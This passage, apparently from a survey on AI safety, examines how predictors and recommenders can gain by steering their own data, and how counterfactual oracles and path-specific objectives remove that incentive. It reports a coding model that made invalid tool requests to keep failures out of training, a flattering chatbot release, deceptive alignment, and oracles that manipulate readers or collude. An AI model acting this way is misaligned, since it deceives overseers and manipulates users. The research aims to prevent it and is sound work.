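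In the supervised test, a learner that predicts 0.6 for B still adds 0.36 to its own loss. But A then has no noise for the next learner to enter that copy of the environment, which lowers that learner's loss by 1. The outer loop compares learners, so lowering another learner's loss in this way makes a learner less likely to survive selection.

Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of training without an outer loop, except in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning experiment, swapping eliminated the failures.

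In the news recommender, context swapping had no clear effect on how quickly or how far the audience changed under population-based training. Without that outer loop, its main effect was to make learning harder. Each simulated audience develops differently, so the best predictions for one may be wrong for another, and a network that moves between audiences has to keep adjusting. The unit tests avoid this problem because their copies stay interchangeable.

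The method also assumes that the copies do not affect each other. A real news site has only one public, but it could divide its readers into groups and rotate its models among them. Readers in different groups would still share articles and talk to one another, so a model could benefit from changes it had caused in another group.

### Recommenders that change what people like

A long-term reward can also create an incentive to influence the data, even without selection between models. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a myopic recommender, trained to maximise immediate engagement, with one trained to maximise engagement over a longer period.

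Their simulated users had preferences that could change in response to the content they expected to see. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those preferences. The long-term recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree.

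Total engagement was 7.49 for the long-term recommender and 5.71 for the myopic one. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same choices by the users' original preferences, the long-term recommender's score was close to zero (−0.08), while the myopic one's was 1.99.

Carroll and colleagues also trained a long-term recommender with a penalty for moving users away from their original preferences, or from the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the score measured by users' original preferences rose to 6.21. The penalty worked almost as well when they trained the recommender using a model of users learned from past choices, which is the only kind a company could have.

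The penalty removes the reward for one harmful kind of influence by rewarding another, because the recommender now gains by keeping preferences close to a chosen path. Myopic training rewards neither, although the myopic recommender still changed people's tastes as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues generally prefer to leave out the incentive to influence preferences, since people also change their preferences for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

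Carroll and colleagues chose their environment so that a long-term recommender would act on the incentive, and caution that real settings may differ. Two later papers study how users might resist. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, showed mathematically that users who cut back on recommended content can limit or prevent changes in their opinions and still benefit from the platform. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users in a social network who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations. Both papers assume rules for how opinions change, so they show what could happen but do not measure how much real recommenders change people.

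### Choosing models by their performance on real users

Companies now routinely choose between models based on their live performance. The best-documented case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users, giving different groups different versions and comparing the results. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

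The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter users and prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway in April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after widespread complaints. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the decision to launch to positive signals from users who had tried the model.

ChatGPT is not a predictor in the sense used here, and selection was not the only cause of the flattery. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, which probably made the model more agreeable. But the A/B test favoured the same behaviour, and OpenAI's tests on prepared questions did not detect it. Whether users return daily also reflects how earlier conversations affected them, which a separate score for each reply would leave out. The published accounts do not establish whether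 HH changed what users wanted or only gave them more of what they already liked.

Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor, is a closer match to a predictor. It predicts a programmer's next action and offers it as a suggestion. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe retraining it on users' responses, with a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. In their simplified account, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is higher than the reward for showing nothing when p exceeds 25%.

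An accepted suggestion counts as a success even if the programmer would otherwise have written something else. Training can therefore reward Tab for changing what people write as well as for predicting it. Users may want this. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Some of the improvement may have come from making no suggestion in hard cases, which Jackson and colleagues intended.

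*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training of Cursor's larger coding model, Composer. The developers originally discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. The developers stopped this by counting invalid requests as failures. This is a real example of a model improving its score by changing which data its training used, but the reward and the filter caused it, so it is not evidence about selection between saved versions.

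Cursor releases new versions of Composer as often as every five hours, after checking each one on a set of evaluations. If the evaluation tasks are fixed, this check gives a version no credit for influencing users. An A/B test can give such credit. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to similar training for coding assistants, recommends releasing a retrained model if an A/B test shows that users accept more of its suggestions. Acceptance could rise because the suggestions are better, or because programmers whose work is hard to predict have turned the feature off.

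Selection can pick up small effects when a company has many users. The newspaper would need roughly 400 concerts per version to distinguish the 0.04 difference in loss from chance, while Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

Which version the newspaper chooses also depends on whether it tests both on the same concerts. Suppose it does, showing 0.6 to half its readers and 1 to the other half. If readers respond to the average forecast of 0.8, concerts sell out 70% of the time. The expected loss is then 0.22 for the version that announces 0.6 and 0.30 for the one that announces 1, so the newspaper chooses the more accurate version. Both versions are scored on the same outcomes, so any change one causes affects the other's score too. When each version has its own concerts, as in the two-season comparison, the newspaper chooses the version that steers.

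### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

A developer can avoid live comparisons by training and testing a forecaster on resolved questions, whose answers are already known. Suppose the newspaper has an archive of past concerts, 60% of which sold out. On those records, always announcing 0.6 gives a loss of 0.24, and always announcing 1 gives 0.40. Population-based training could compare thousands of versions on this archive without rewarding any of them for changing a result, because the results are already fixed.

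Selecting between versions of a predictor can reward influence even if every question has an answer by the time training begins. If each version published forecasts while its questions were still open, and the developer later compared their scores, those scores would reflect any effect the forecasts had on the answers. To prevent this, the developer can score every version on the same recorded answers, including only questions whose answers none of the versions could have affected.

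Krueger and colleagues say that offline training is a common way to hide the incentive, but warn that it can be brittle if developers do not know what it is hiding. For example, a company might train a forecaster only on old questions, then bring the incentive back by picking whichever of two finished versions was more accurate over a month of public use.

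## Whether a predictor could learn to seek data and compute without being rewarded for it

Suppose a developer avoids outer loops and trains one weather predictor by gradient descent on an archive of old records, and nobody sees the forecasts until training is over. This training never rewards a predictor for influencing its data. Some AI safety researchers still think it could produce a capable predictor that tends to acquire more data and computing power, because those would help it predict.

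In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that an AI whose goal is to answer questions must also have subgoals, such as choosing efficient strategies, improving its own code and obtaining the information it needs.

### From choosing what to compute to acquiring resources

The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* explains the argument in more detail. It uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that considers a wide range of actions, including hacking its own hardware, and picks whichever best serves its objective.

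A predictor with limited computation has to choose how to use it. A weather predictor with one second to produce a forecast, for example, may have time to study the satellite images closely or to simulate an approaching storm, but not both. According to the post, a powerful predictor makes thousands of such decisions every second, including which inputs to look at, which calculations to do first and when to stop. Training has shaped these decisions to lower the loss, so together they already resemble the choices of something that pursues accuracy. If the predictor later becomes able to hack its hardware for more resources, the post's author expects it to use that ability to improve its accuracy too.

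The author calls this a default assumption and does not claim that it must happen. A predictor could have general abilities without using them to break out of its computer. But the author thinks training would have given it those abilities only if it was already using them to lower its error.

The argument is weakest where it moves from choosing calculations well to acquiring resources. Two weather predictors could make identical forecasts during training but choose their calculations in different ways. One follows a fixed rule to study the satellite images whenever the air pressure is falling quickly. The other searches for whichever available action would lower its error most, which in the archive leads it to study the images in exactly the same cases. Only the second would take over extra hardware once it could. Limited computation explains why training produces good choices about what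 to calculate, but it doesn't establish that a search for the best action produces them. The post's answer is that very hard prediction problems favour general methods over collections of rules.

### What a predictor learns about its own actions

Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to this argument and several related ones in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Their paper is about imitation learners, which are predictors trained to forecast what a person would do or write next, but their reply to this argument applies to other predictors too.

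Cohen and Hutter accept for the sake of argument that a predictor might contain a goal-directed part that decides what to calculate. Such a part needs some expectation of what each choice will lead to, and they compare two possibilities. In the simpler one, Model N, a choice affects only the calculation in progress, and nothing matters once the forecast is finished. In Model M, the choice also changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, which can affect the rest of the world.

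Both models fit everything that happened in training, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effect before it produces its output. Model M needs an extra component for effects that the predictor has never observed, so Cohen and Hutter expect training to produce Model N. A part that relied on Model N would have no reason to look for a way to take over hardware. It could learn that calculations can have outside effects if one disturbed the hardware by accident, but this is very unlikely.

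Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M adds complexity even for a predictor that already knows a great deal about the world, presumably including computers and perhaps its own. Their reason is that a description of the Earth covers only what the computer actually does, whereas choosing between actions requires estimating what would happen under each one. The predictor would therefore also need to link its possible choices to the state of one particular machine.

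This reply is fairly persuasive for a predictor that trains only on an archive. It is weaker for a forecaster trained to search the web or request extra compute, because its choices then visibly affect more than its own calculation. Such training would also reward the forecaster for obtaining data and compute, at least through the channels developers provide. The reply also assumes that gradient descent would favour the simpler model, which Cohen and Hutter did not test experimentally.

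### The present cost of a later benefit

A commenter on the LessWrong post raised a different objection, that gradient descent discourages a predictor from making a worse forecast now to make later forecasts easier. The worse forecast has a higher loss, so gradient descent weakens whatever part of the network produced it. Only credit for the later improvement could offset this, and ordinary training doesn't give any.

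Suppose a predictor distorts a forecast in a way that leads people to collect cleaner data. The distortion adds 0.01 to its loss now and takes 0.002 off its loss in each of the next 100 rounds. The reductions offset the initial increase after five rounds and total 0.2, so the net reduction is 0.19. But the gradient in the first round reflects only the increase of 0.01. The gradients in later rounds are computed with the data held fixed, so they don't reinforce the distortion for having made the data cleaner.

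The same thing happens if the predictor has the opportunity in every round. Let s, between 0 and 1, measure how far it distorts each forecast, and suppose its loss would be 0.24 without any distortion. After 100 rounds at a constant s, the loss in each round is

0.24 + 0.01s − 0.2s.

Full distortion would therefore lower the loss to 0.05. But the saving of 0.2s comes from distortions in earlier rounds, which the current update can't change, so the gradient in any one round is +0.01. Training gradually reduces s to 0, and the loss rises back to 0.24. An outer loop that compared predictors over enough rounds could favour the distortion instead.

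The commenter also described this more formally, using the gap between a predictor's loss on the data that arise while it is in use and the lowest loss any predictor could have had on the same data. Ordinary training tends to shrink this gap. For the newspaper whose forecasts affect concert sales, announcing 1 gives a loss of 0.20, but a forecast of 0.8 would have had a loss of 0.16 on the same concerts, so the gap is 0.04. Announcing 0.6 leaves no gap, even though its loss is higher.

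The post's author pointed out that a predictor could also close the gap by making outcomes so random that no predictor could do better than chance. The commenter replied that gradient descent would not lead to this, because a predictor could lower its present loss by learning any pattern that remained in the data, while destroying the pattern would help only later.

### Where this reply fails

A predictor can influence its data without becoming less accurate. In the bank example, forecasts of 30% and 95% both match the frequencies they cause, so the accuracy term is zero at each. Gradient descent would not move a predictor away from the harmful forecast once it got there. Similarly, suppose a weather predictor writes a short explanation with each forecast, and several wordings fit its training data equally well, but one happens to persuade readers to install more weather stations. The gradient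 would neither discourage nor favour that wording, so something else would have to make the predictor choose it regularly.

The reply also does not cover benefits that arrive immediately. If a predictor took over a second processor halfway through a calculation, the extra power could improve the forecast in progress. Ordinary gradient descent would probably not reinforce this, because it traces each parameter's effect through the network's specified operations, and taking over a processor is not one of them. Reinforcement learning could reinforce it, since it compares the measured results of different actions. If developers use reinforcement learning to train a forecaster to decide how long to calculate, the forecaster will tend to use more time whenever that improves its score, unless they penalize it for the time.

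A predictor that has already come to value long-run accuracy is a harder case. AI safety researchers use the term "inner optimiser" or "mesa-optimiser" for a goal-pursuing process that arises inside a trained model without anyone specifying it. An inner optimiser that valued total accuracy would choose the distortion in the example, since it gains 0.19 overall. Gradient descent would penalise each distortion made during training. But if the whole archive is fixed, distorting a forecast brings no later benefit, so an inner optimiser that understood this would forecast as accurately as it could. It would then have the same loss as a predictor with no such goal, and might begin to distort its forecasts only after release.

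This is a version of the deceptive alignment argument, which Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019 about trained systems in general. They argued that an inner optimiser could behave well during training so that gradient descent leaves its goal intact, then pursue that goal later. Cohen and Hutter doubt that this could happen in an imitation learner, for two reasons.

First, training shapes an inner optimiser only through the accuracy of its current forecast, so the optimiser needs no concept of a future beyond that forecast. If it doesn't believe that it will still exist after the next update, it has no reason to protect its goal.

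Their second reason is that scheming would take up parameters the network could use for something else. A deceptive imitation learner imitates people accurately in training, so some part of it must work out what a person would do. The scheming part then only approves that answer every time. Gradient descent could lower the loss by turning the scheming part's parameters to some useful purpose, and the scheming part could do little to prevent this, since its only safe choice is to approve. Cohen and Hutter put less weight on this argument because it depends on the network's design. In many networks the same parameters serve several functions, so the two parts could overlap.

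According to the LessWrong post, a weak inner optimiser would know only how to predict well, and by the time it learned how to do anything else, it would be capable enough to hide. The commenter replied that gradient descent builds networks gradually, so before part of a network could reliably recognise training, earlier versions of that part would sometimes mistake training for deployment, distort a forecast and be weakened for it. How likely training is to produce a deceptive network also depends on how rare dangerous predictors are among accurate ones, which researchers dispute.

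### Goals learned from human text

Language models, which predict text one piece at a time, can acquire something like a goal more directly, because human writing includes many attempts to get data and computing power. Suppose the training text includes emails in which scientists ask for more time on a shared computer. A model that predicts those emails well can also write similar ones. If a developer later lets it send emails on behalf of a research project, it may ask for computer time because a scientist in that position would. The present-cost reply doesn't apply here, because reproducing the request lowers the loss. Training rewards the model for matching what people wrote, not for obtaining computer time.

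Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worried that this could go further. People make decisions partly by planning, so a flexible model trained to imitate them should learn an approximation of that process, which would be an inner optimiser. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, the danger is that "achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". If the training data contain many people who reliably find the cheapest train ticket, a model might learn to get the cheapest ticket by any means, including means no person would use. At the extreme, the surest way to achieve almost any goal would be to control every resource that could affect it.

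Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to fit all its training data. They argue that a model that imitated people in most situations and planned perfectly in a few would be strange and not at all simple. People have also never planned perfectly in the extreme sense, which would include taking over the world to be sure of getting a cheap ticket. They expect training to make any small change to the model that would help it match the data better.

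They also consider the claim that a model able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan, and could therefore use it for itself. A planning procedure takes a goal, a list of possible actions and some knowledge of their effects, and returns a plan. A plan to get computers built by sending emails has no effect until someone sends the emails. Having to imitate people explains why the model would contain a planning procedure, but not why anything would carry out its plans.

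Developers now often supply the missing step by connecting language models to email and other tools. Cohen and Hutter must then answer that the model would carry out only the sort of plan a person would make. They give this answer for a model that writes a story about an AI taking over the world. A human author doesn't know how to do that, so an accurate imitation of the author's writing would not contain a working plan, even if the character's actions were connected to the internet.

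Cohen and Hutter's general argument is similarly that a model that gained total control over humanity would be a very poor imitation of a human, since no human has ever done so. This is a reason to doubt the most extreme outcomes, but not ordinary resource-seeking, which people do all the time. The argument also relies on a record in which nobody had the opportunity to take total control, and an accurate imitation of people who had that opportunity might behave differently. Cohen and Hutter do not extend the argument to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider much more dangerous.

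A stronger guarantee is possible if a person remains available. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that can hand decisions back to the human it imitates. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about this work, explains that the imitator asks for help when plausible models of the person disagree about probabilities. An inner optimiser in one of those models could not change the output unnoticed, because its prediction would differ from the others. Any event that would be unlikely with the person in charge then has a bounded probability with the imitator in charge, and requests for help quickly become less frequent.

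### Whether language models prepare for later words

A goal-directed part that valued later accuracy would need some ability to prepare for later predictions, and researchers have looked for this ability in language models. Most language models are transformers, which process text in short pieces called tokens, often whole words. At each token, a transformer computes internal values, called hidden states, and predicts the next token. At later tokens, it can use the hidden states from earlier ones.

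Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, point out that ordinary training is not myopic within a text. The total loss adds up the losses at every token, and the loss at token j depends on the calculations at every token up to j. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at token j, and θᵢ for the parameters as the model uses them at token i. The gradient is then

sum over all i and all j ≥ i of ∇ℓⱼ with respect to θᵢ.

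The terms with j = i give each calculation credit for the prediction it makes immediately, and those with j > i also give it credit for helping with later ones. Suppose that storing a useful intermediate result raises the loss at one token by 0.01 and lowers the loss at each of the next 100 by 0.002. The ordinary gradient counts the net reduction of 0.19. If a developer deletes the terms with j > i, it counts only the 0.01 increase.

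Wu and colleagues use "pre-caching" for a model computing something irrelevant to its present prediction because it will help later. Their alternative explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that whatever helps the present prediction also happens to help later ones. To tell these apart, they trained some models normally and others with "myopic training", which removes the terms that credit a computation for helping later predictions.

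The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers. It usually has to repeat the current number, but occasionally it has to add up the sines of the previous ten. It can do this well only by computing each sine in advance. When sums came up 10% of the time, normally trained models had an error of 0.016 and myopic ones 0.97, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Normally trained models still computed sines in advance when sums came up only 1% of the time, even though about 90% of the sines were never needed.

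On ordinary text, deleting the later credit made much less difference, raising the loss of GPT-2, a small language model, from 3.28 to 3.40. A version that could not read earlier hidden states had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier context. Wu and colleagues also estimated that preparing for later tokens raises GPT-2's loss on the current token by only about 0.02. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small models. In tests on larger models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important with size.

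The amount of preparation also depends on the text. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), tiny models trained on simple children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. The myopic models learned basic grammar about as well as the normal ones, so credit from later predictions seems to have helped with more complex properties of the stories.

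Many studies look for planning by reading future tokens from a model's hidden states. Rofin and colleagues found that this can be misleading. In Gemma 2, a Google model, the features that most affected later predictions were less useful than others for reading off future tokens. A model can also compute something at a token where the result isn't useful, because it applies the same parameters at every token and the result is useful at others.

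### Planning a particular word

Better evidence comes from changing a model's hidden states and observing what it writes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning: a model must have an internal representation that causes it to write a certain later word, and that representation must also shape the words before that word. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" over "a" because "accountant" will follow.

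Hanna and Ameisen tested models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, with up to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features that represented the later word made models less likely to write "an", and amplifying those features corrected many of the mistakes.

Planning over a whole line of verse was much weaker. Earlier research found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the rhyme "rabbit" before starting a line, then wrote "His hunger was like a starving" to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger Qwen models switch to a different rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did.

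A model's size does not determine whether it plans a rhyme in this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from hidden states at the line break in the largest models of three families, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information there. When they replaced those states with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. The larger Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they continued to rely on the last word of the previous line.

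How far ahead models prepare also varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that small models trained on an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths prepared for much more distant ones. *LightMTP* (2026), which studies training that explicitly rewards models for anticipating several tokens ahead, found that beyond some point more anticipation makes next-token predictions worse.

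### Preparing a calculation and changing the text

None of this requires a model to influence the text it predicts. During ordinary training, the text is fixed. If a model wrongly predicts "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is", the training text still continues with "an accountant". A model can lower its later losses by storing a useful calculation, and the gradient reinforces this. But it can't lower them by steering towards a more predictable sentence, because the original sentence continues regardless of its prediction. If the reduction of 0.002 in loss at each of 100 later tokens could come only from an easier text, it would never occur in training, and the gradient would reflect only the 0.01 increase in loss.

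After training, the model writes its own text, so its choices affect what it has to predict next. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) gives an example from a task in which models generated random samples. At first, their hidden states contained much less information about distant tokens than about near ones. As the models' own output accumulated, the hidden states predicted what would come next much better, accounting for nearly 80% of the variation in a Llama model and almost all of it in a Qwen model. The models made their own text more predictable, but this is not evidence that they wrote it for that purpose.

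The argument for resource-seeking depends on models learning preparation as a general habit, which they would extend from their own calculations to the text and then to the outside world. Hanna and Ameisen found that choosing "an" and writing a rhyme relied on different mechanisms, and that a model could have one without the other. They suggest that models learn to plan separately for each task, starting with the tasks that most affect the loss. These findings are evidence against a single general search for accuracy in the models they studied, though those models were small by current standards and the tasks were simple.

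Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that training on fixed text reduces the pressure to plan, since the model is given the correct next word whatever it predicted. They expect more pressure to plan from reinforcement learning on a model's own output, where an early mistake makes the rest of the answer harder to complete. Such training would also reward a model for choosing words that make its later words easier to get right.

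## Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Training on fixed records doesn't reward a predictor for influencing events, but records go out of date. A developer who wants to keep training on current events needs outcomes that the predictor's own answers did not affect. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes hiding a few randomly chosen answers and scoring only those.

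The method is designed for a deliberately pessimistic case. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade somebody to release it, and it would then collect the highest reward available. An ordinary oracle would give that answer every time. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its motive to manipulate the reader, but an oracle that never receives a reward has no reason to answer correctly either.

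### How the counterfactual oracle works

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their solution a counterfactual oracle. If the newspaper used one to forecast concert sales, each forecast would go through these steps:

1. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call hiding an answer an "erasure", and here it might happen 5% of the time.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the newspaper switches it off. Only then does anyone read the answer.
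4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the result and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was.

Let F be the quantity to forecast, which is 1 if the concert sells out and 0 if it does not. Let I be 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and let S be a proper scoring rule. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o).

Answers that people read add nothing to the expected reward, whatever they cause, so the oracle's best answer depends only on what happens after an erasure. Write E for the erasure. Since nobody reads an erased answer, the expected value of F after an erasure is the same for every answer:

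expected F given E and o = expected F given E.

A proper scoring rule then makes this value the best answer. The oracle gains nothing from an answer that would persuade a reader to release it, because if anyone reads the answer, the reward has already been fixed at zero.

The oracle must not be able to influence the random draw. If the reward is the negative of the squared error, an erased answer gets at most zero, while a published one gets zero regardless of its accuracy. An oracle that could affect the draw would therefore gain by making erasures rarer.

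The method also works for a sequence predictor, which has no reward and simply forecasts the next observation from the history so far. After an erasure, the developer adds a special symbol, e, to the history. The predictor always forecasts the next observation, x, as if e had just appeared. If h is the history, and p and p′ are any two predictions, the set-up must satisfy

P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′).

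Once an erasure has occurred, the prediction does not affect what happens next. Without the symbol, a predictor with a public output would have to look for a self-consistent forecast, and there may be several. The forecast with the symbol avoids this circularity. The difference between the two forecasts also roughly measures how much publication changes events.

### The price of ignoring readers

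Suppose a concert has a 40% chance of selling out if the newspaper prints no forecast, and a chance of 0.3 + 0.5q if it prints a forecast of q. Only concerts without a printed forecast count towards the oracle's reward, so it answers 0.4. The newspaper prints this answer, and the concert then sells out with probability 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

When people read the forecast, it is ten percentage points too low. Its expected squared error is then 0.26, compared with 0.24 for the self-consistent forecast of 0.6 and 0.20 for a forecast of 1. The oracle's reward gives it no incentive to move towards 1, even though that forecast would be more accurate when read.

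More training does not close the gap, as Armstrong and O'Rourke showed with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the prediction was published, a company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's prediction. A company that would have made 6 with the prediction hidden therefore made 7.8 when the network published a prediction of 6. The network learned only from erasures, the cases where its prediction was hidden. Its error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, and even a perfectly trained network would have a mean squared error of about 19 on them.

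Each erasure also leaves the user without a forecast. At an erasure rate of 5%, the newspaper would need about 8,000 concerts to collect 400 scored answers, and it would have no forecast for those 400. The outcome must also be measurable when nobody reads the oracle's answer. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, it has to test the treatment even after an erasure, or the answer can't be scored.

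None of this matters much for weather forecasts, which barely affect the weather. For questions where publishing the answer could change the outcome, a developer could instead have a predictor forecast the outcome given each possible published answer, or score several predictors against one another.

Some questions are useful because they are about what would happen if nobody read the answer. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles. One entry proposed asking which posts on an AI alignment forum would be the most highly rated over some future period. If the answer was erased, an automatic system would compare the predicted posts with the real ones. Otherwise, researchers could read work that they would have taken months to write. Reading it would change what they wrote next, but the predicted posts would be just as useful.

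### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but has the oracle choose each one from a list. The developer fills the list with answers that are very unlikely to get the oracle released. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no".

The reward depends on what happens after people have acted on the answer. For an oracle asked which of n shares will do best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the chosen share's rank at the end of the week, so the best share earns 1 and the worst earns 0. People can also judge the result subjectively. For example, a funder could pay for the research project that the oracle picks and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

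This design does not stop the oracle from making its answers come true. Suppose the newspaper asks whether a concert will sell out, and readers treat "yes" as a forecast of 1 and "no" as a forecast of 0. If nobody read the answer, "no" would be right 60% of the time and "yes" 40%. But a published "no" is right 70% of the time and a published "yes" 80%, so the oracle answers "yes" and causes many of the sell-outs it predicts.

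Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking only questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that publishing the answer does not change which answer is best. The concert question fails this test. Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers may prevent elaborate manipulation, but a self-fulfilling answer can still do harm. If depositors trust the oracle, answering "yes" when asked whether there will be a run on a bank is enough to start one.

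Several short answers can also combine into a dangerous long one. If messages of up to five bits seem safe, a developer might ask one oracle for the first half of a ten-bit answer and another for the second half. Each half comes from a list of 32 messages, but there are 1,024 combinations, which nobody has checked. The developer can avoid this by verifying and rewarding the first half before asking for the second. If only the complete answer can be verified, the two oracles could increase their reward by each supplying half of a harmful message.

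### Which arrow each design cuts

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) compares an ordinary oracle with the counterfactual one by drawing each as a causal influence diagram. This is a graph with nodes for a system's decision, its reward and the relevant facts about the world. An arrow means that one node directly affects another. A system can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that part, to its reward.

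For an ordinary oracle the chain is answer → world → reward. The counterfactual oracle always lacks one of the two arrows:

| Design | Answer → world | World → reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | present | present |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | present | cut |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer hidden | cut | present |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | present, for listed answers only | present |

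A more predictable world would still raise the oracle's reward when its answer is hidden, but an answer that nobody reads cannot make the world more predictable. Answers that people read can change the world, but they aren't scored.

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw the same design as a single diagram with two copies of the world. The answer affects the actual world, while the reward depends on a counterfactual world in which nobody reads the answer.

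These conclusions depend on the arrows being correct. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that leaving a real causal link out of a diagram can lead to wrong conclusions about incentives. For instance, if an oracle could tamper with its automatic scorer, the table above would be missing an arrow from the answer to the reward that bypasses the readers.

### Path-specific objectives

The counterfactual oracle is a special case of the method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) first mark part of the world as "delicate" because it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as people's political beliefs. Training then credits an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

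Let a be an action, d a default action, and Z(d) the way the delicate part would develop after the default. The path-specific objective scores a by

U(a, Z(d)),

which is the reward for taking action a while the delicate part develops as if the system had taken d. The action cannot change Z(d), so the system gains nothing by trying to control the delicate part.

In the concert example, the delicate part is the readers' reaction, and the best forecast depends on the default. If the default is to print nothing, the best forecast is 0.4, as with the counterfactual oracle. If the default is to print 0.5, concerts sell out 55% of the time, so the best forecast is 0.55. The default can also be a separate sample from the predictor's own forecasts, so that the newspaper publishes one sampled forecast and scores another. Training can then settle at 0.6, where the forecast is correct for the people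 who read it. All three defaults remove the reward for steering, so a developer can choose among them based on how accurate the resulting forecasts are.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small game, where a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. The short path earns a reward of 10. The long path earns 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent scored as if the person were still blocking the short path takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path, because it adapts to changes in the delicate part, here the person's position, even though it gains nothing by causing them.

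They then used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, treating readers' preferences as delicate. During population-based training, they scored each network as if its recommendations had not affected readers' preferences. Preferences changed less than with ordinary scoring, with little loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer.

Preferences still drifted, as they do in this simulation even when recommendations are random. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. They know of no general way to prove that something is stable.

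The method also needs an estimate of Z(d). When effects unfold over several steps, developers cannot get this estimate from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. A counterfactual oracle avoids this difficulty for a single forecast, because each erasure is an experiment in which the newspaper actually prints nothing and then observes the result.

### Supervised learning on randomly chosen episodes

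Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that the design is a familiar kind of supervised learning. Erasing an answer means choosing its question as a training example. The predictor learns from recorded outcomes that its answer did not affect, it keeps learning after release, and a random draw picks the examples.

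In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano had already explained why the random draw matters. If the developer picks the training examples after the system has answered, and the system cannot predict which ones, the training questions cannot differ noticeably from the rest. A system that behaves well on the training questions must therefore behave well on the others. An archive gives no such guarantee, because the questions people ask change over time.

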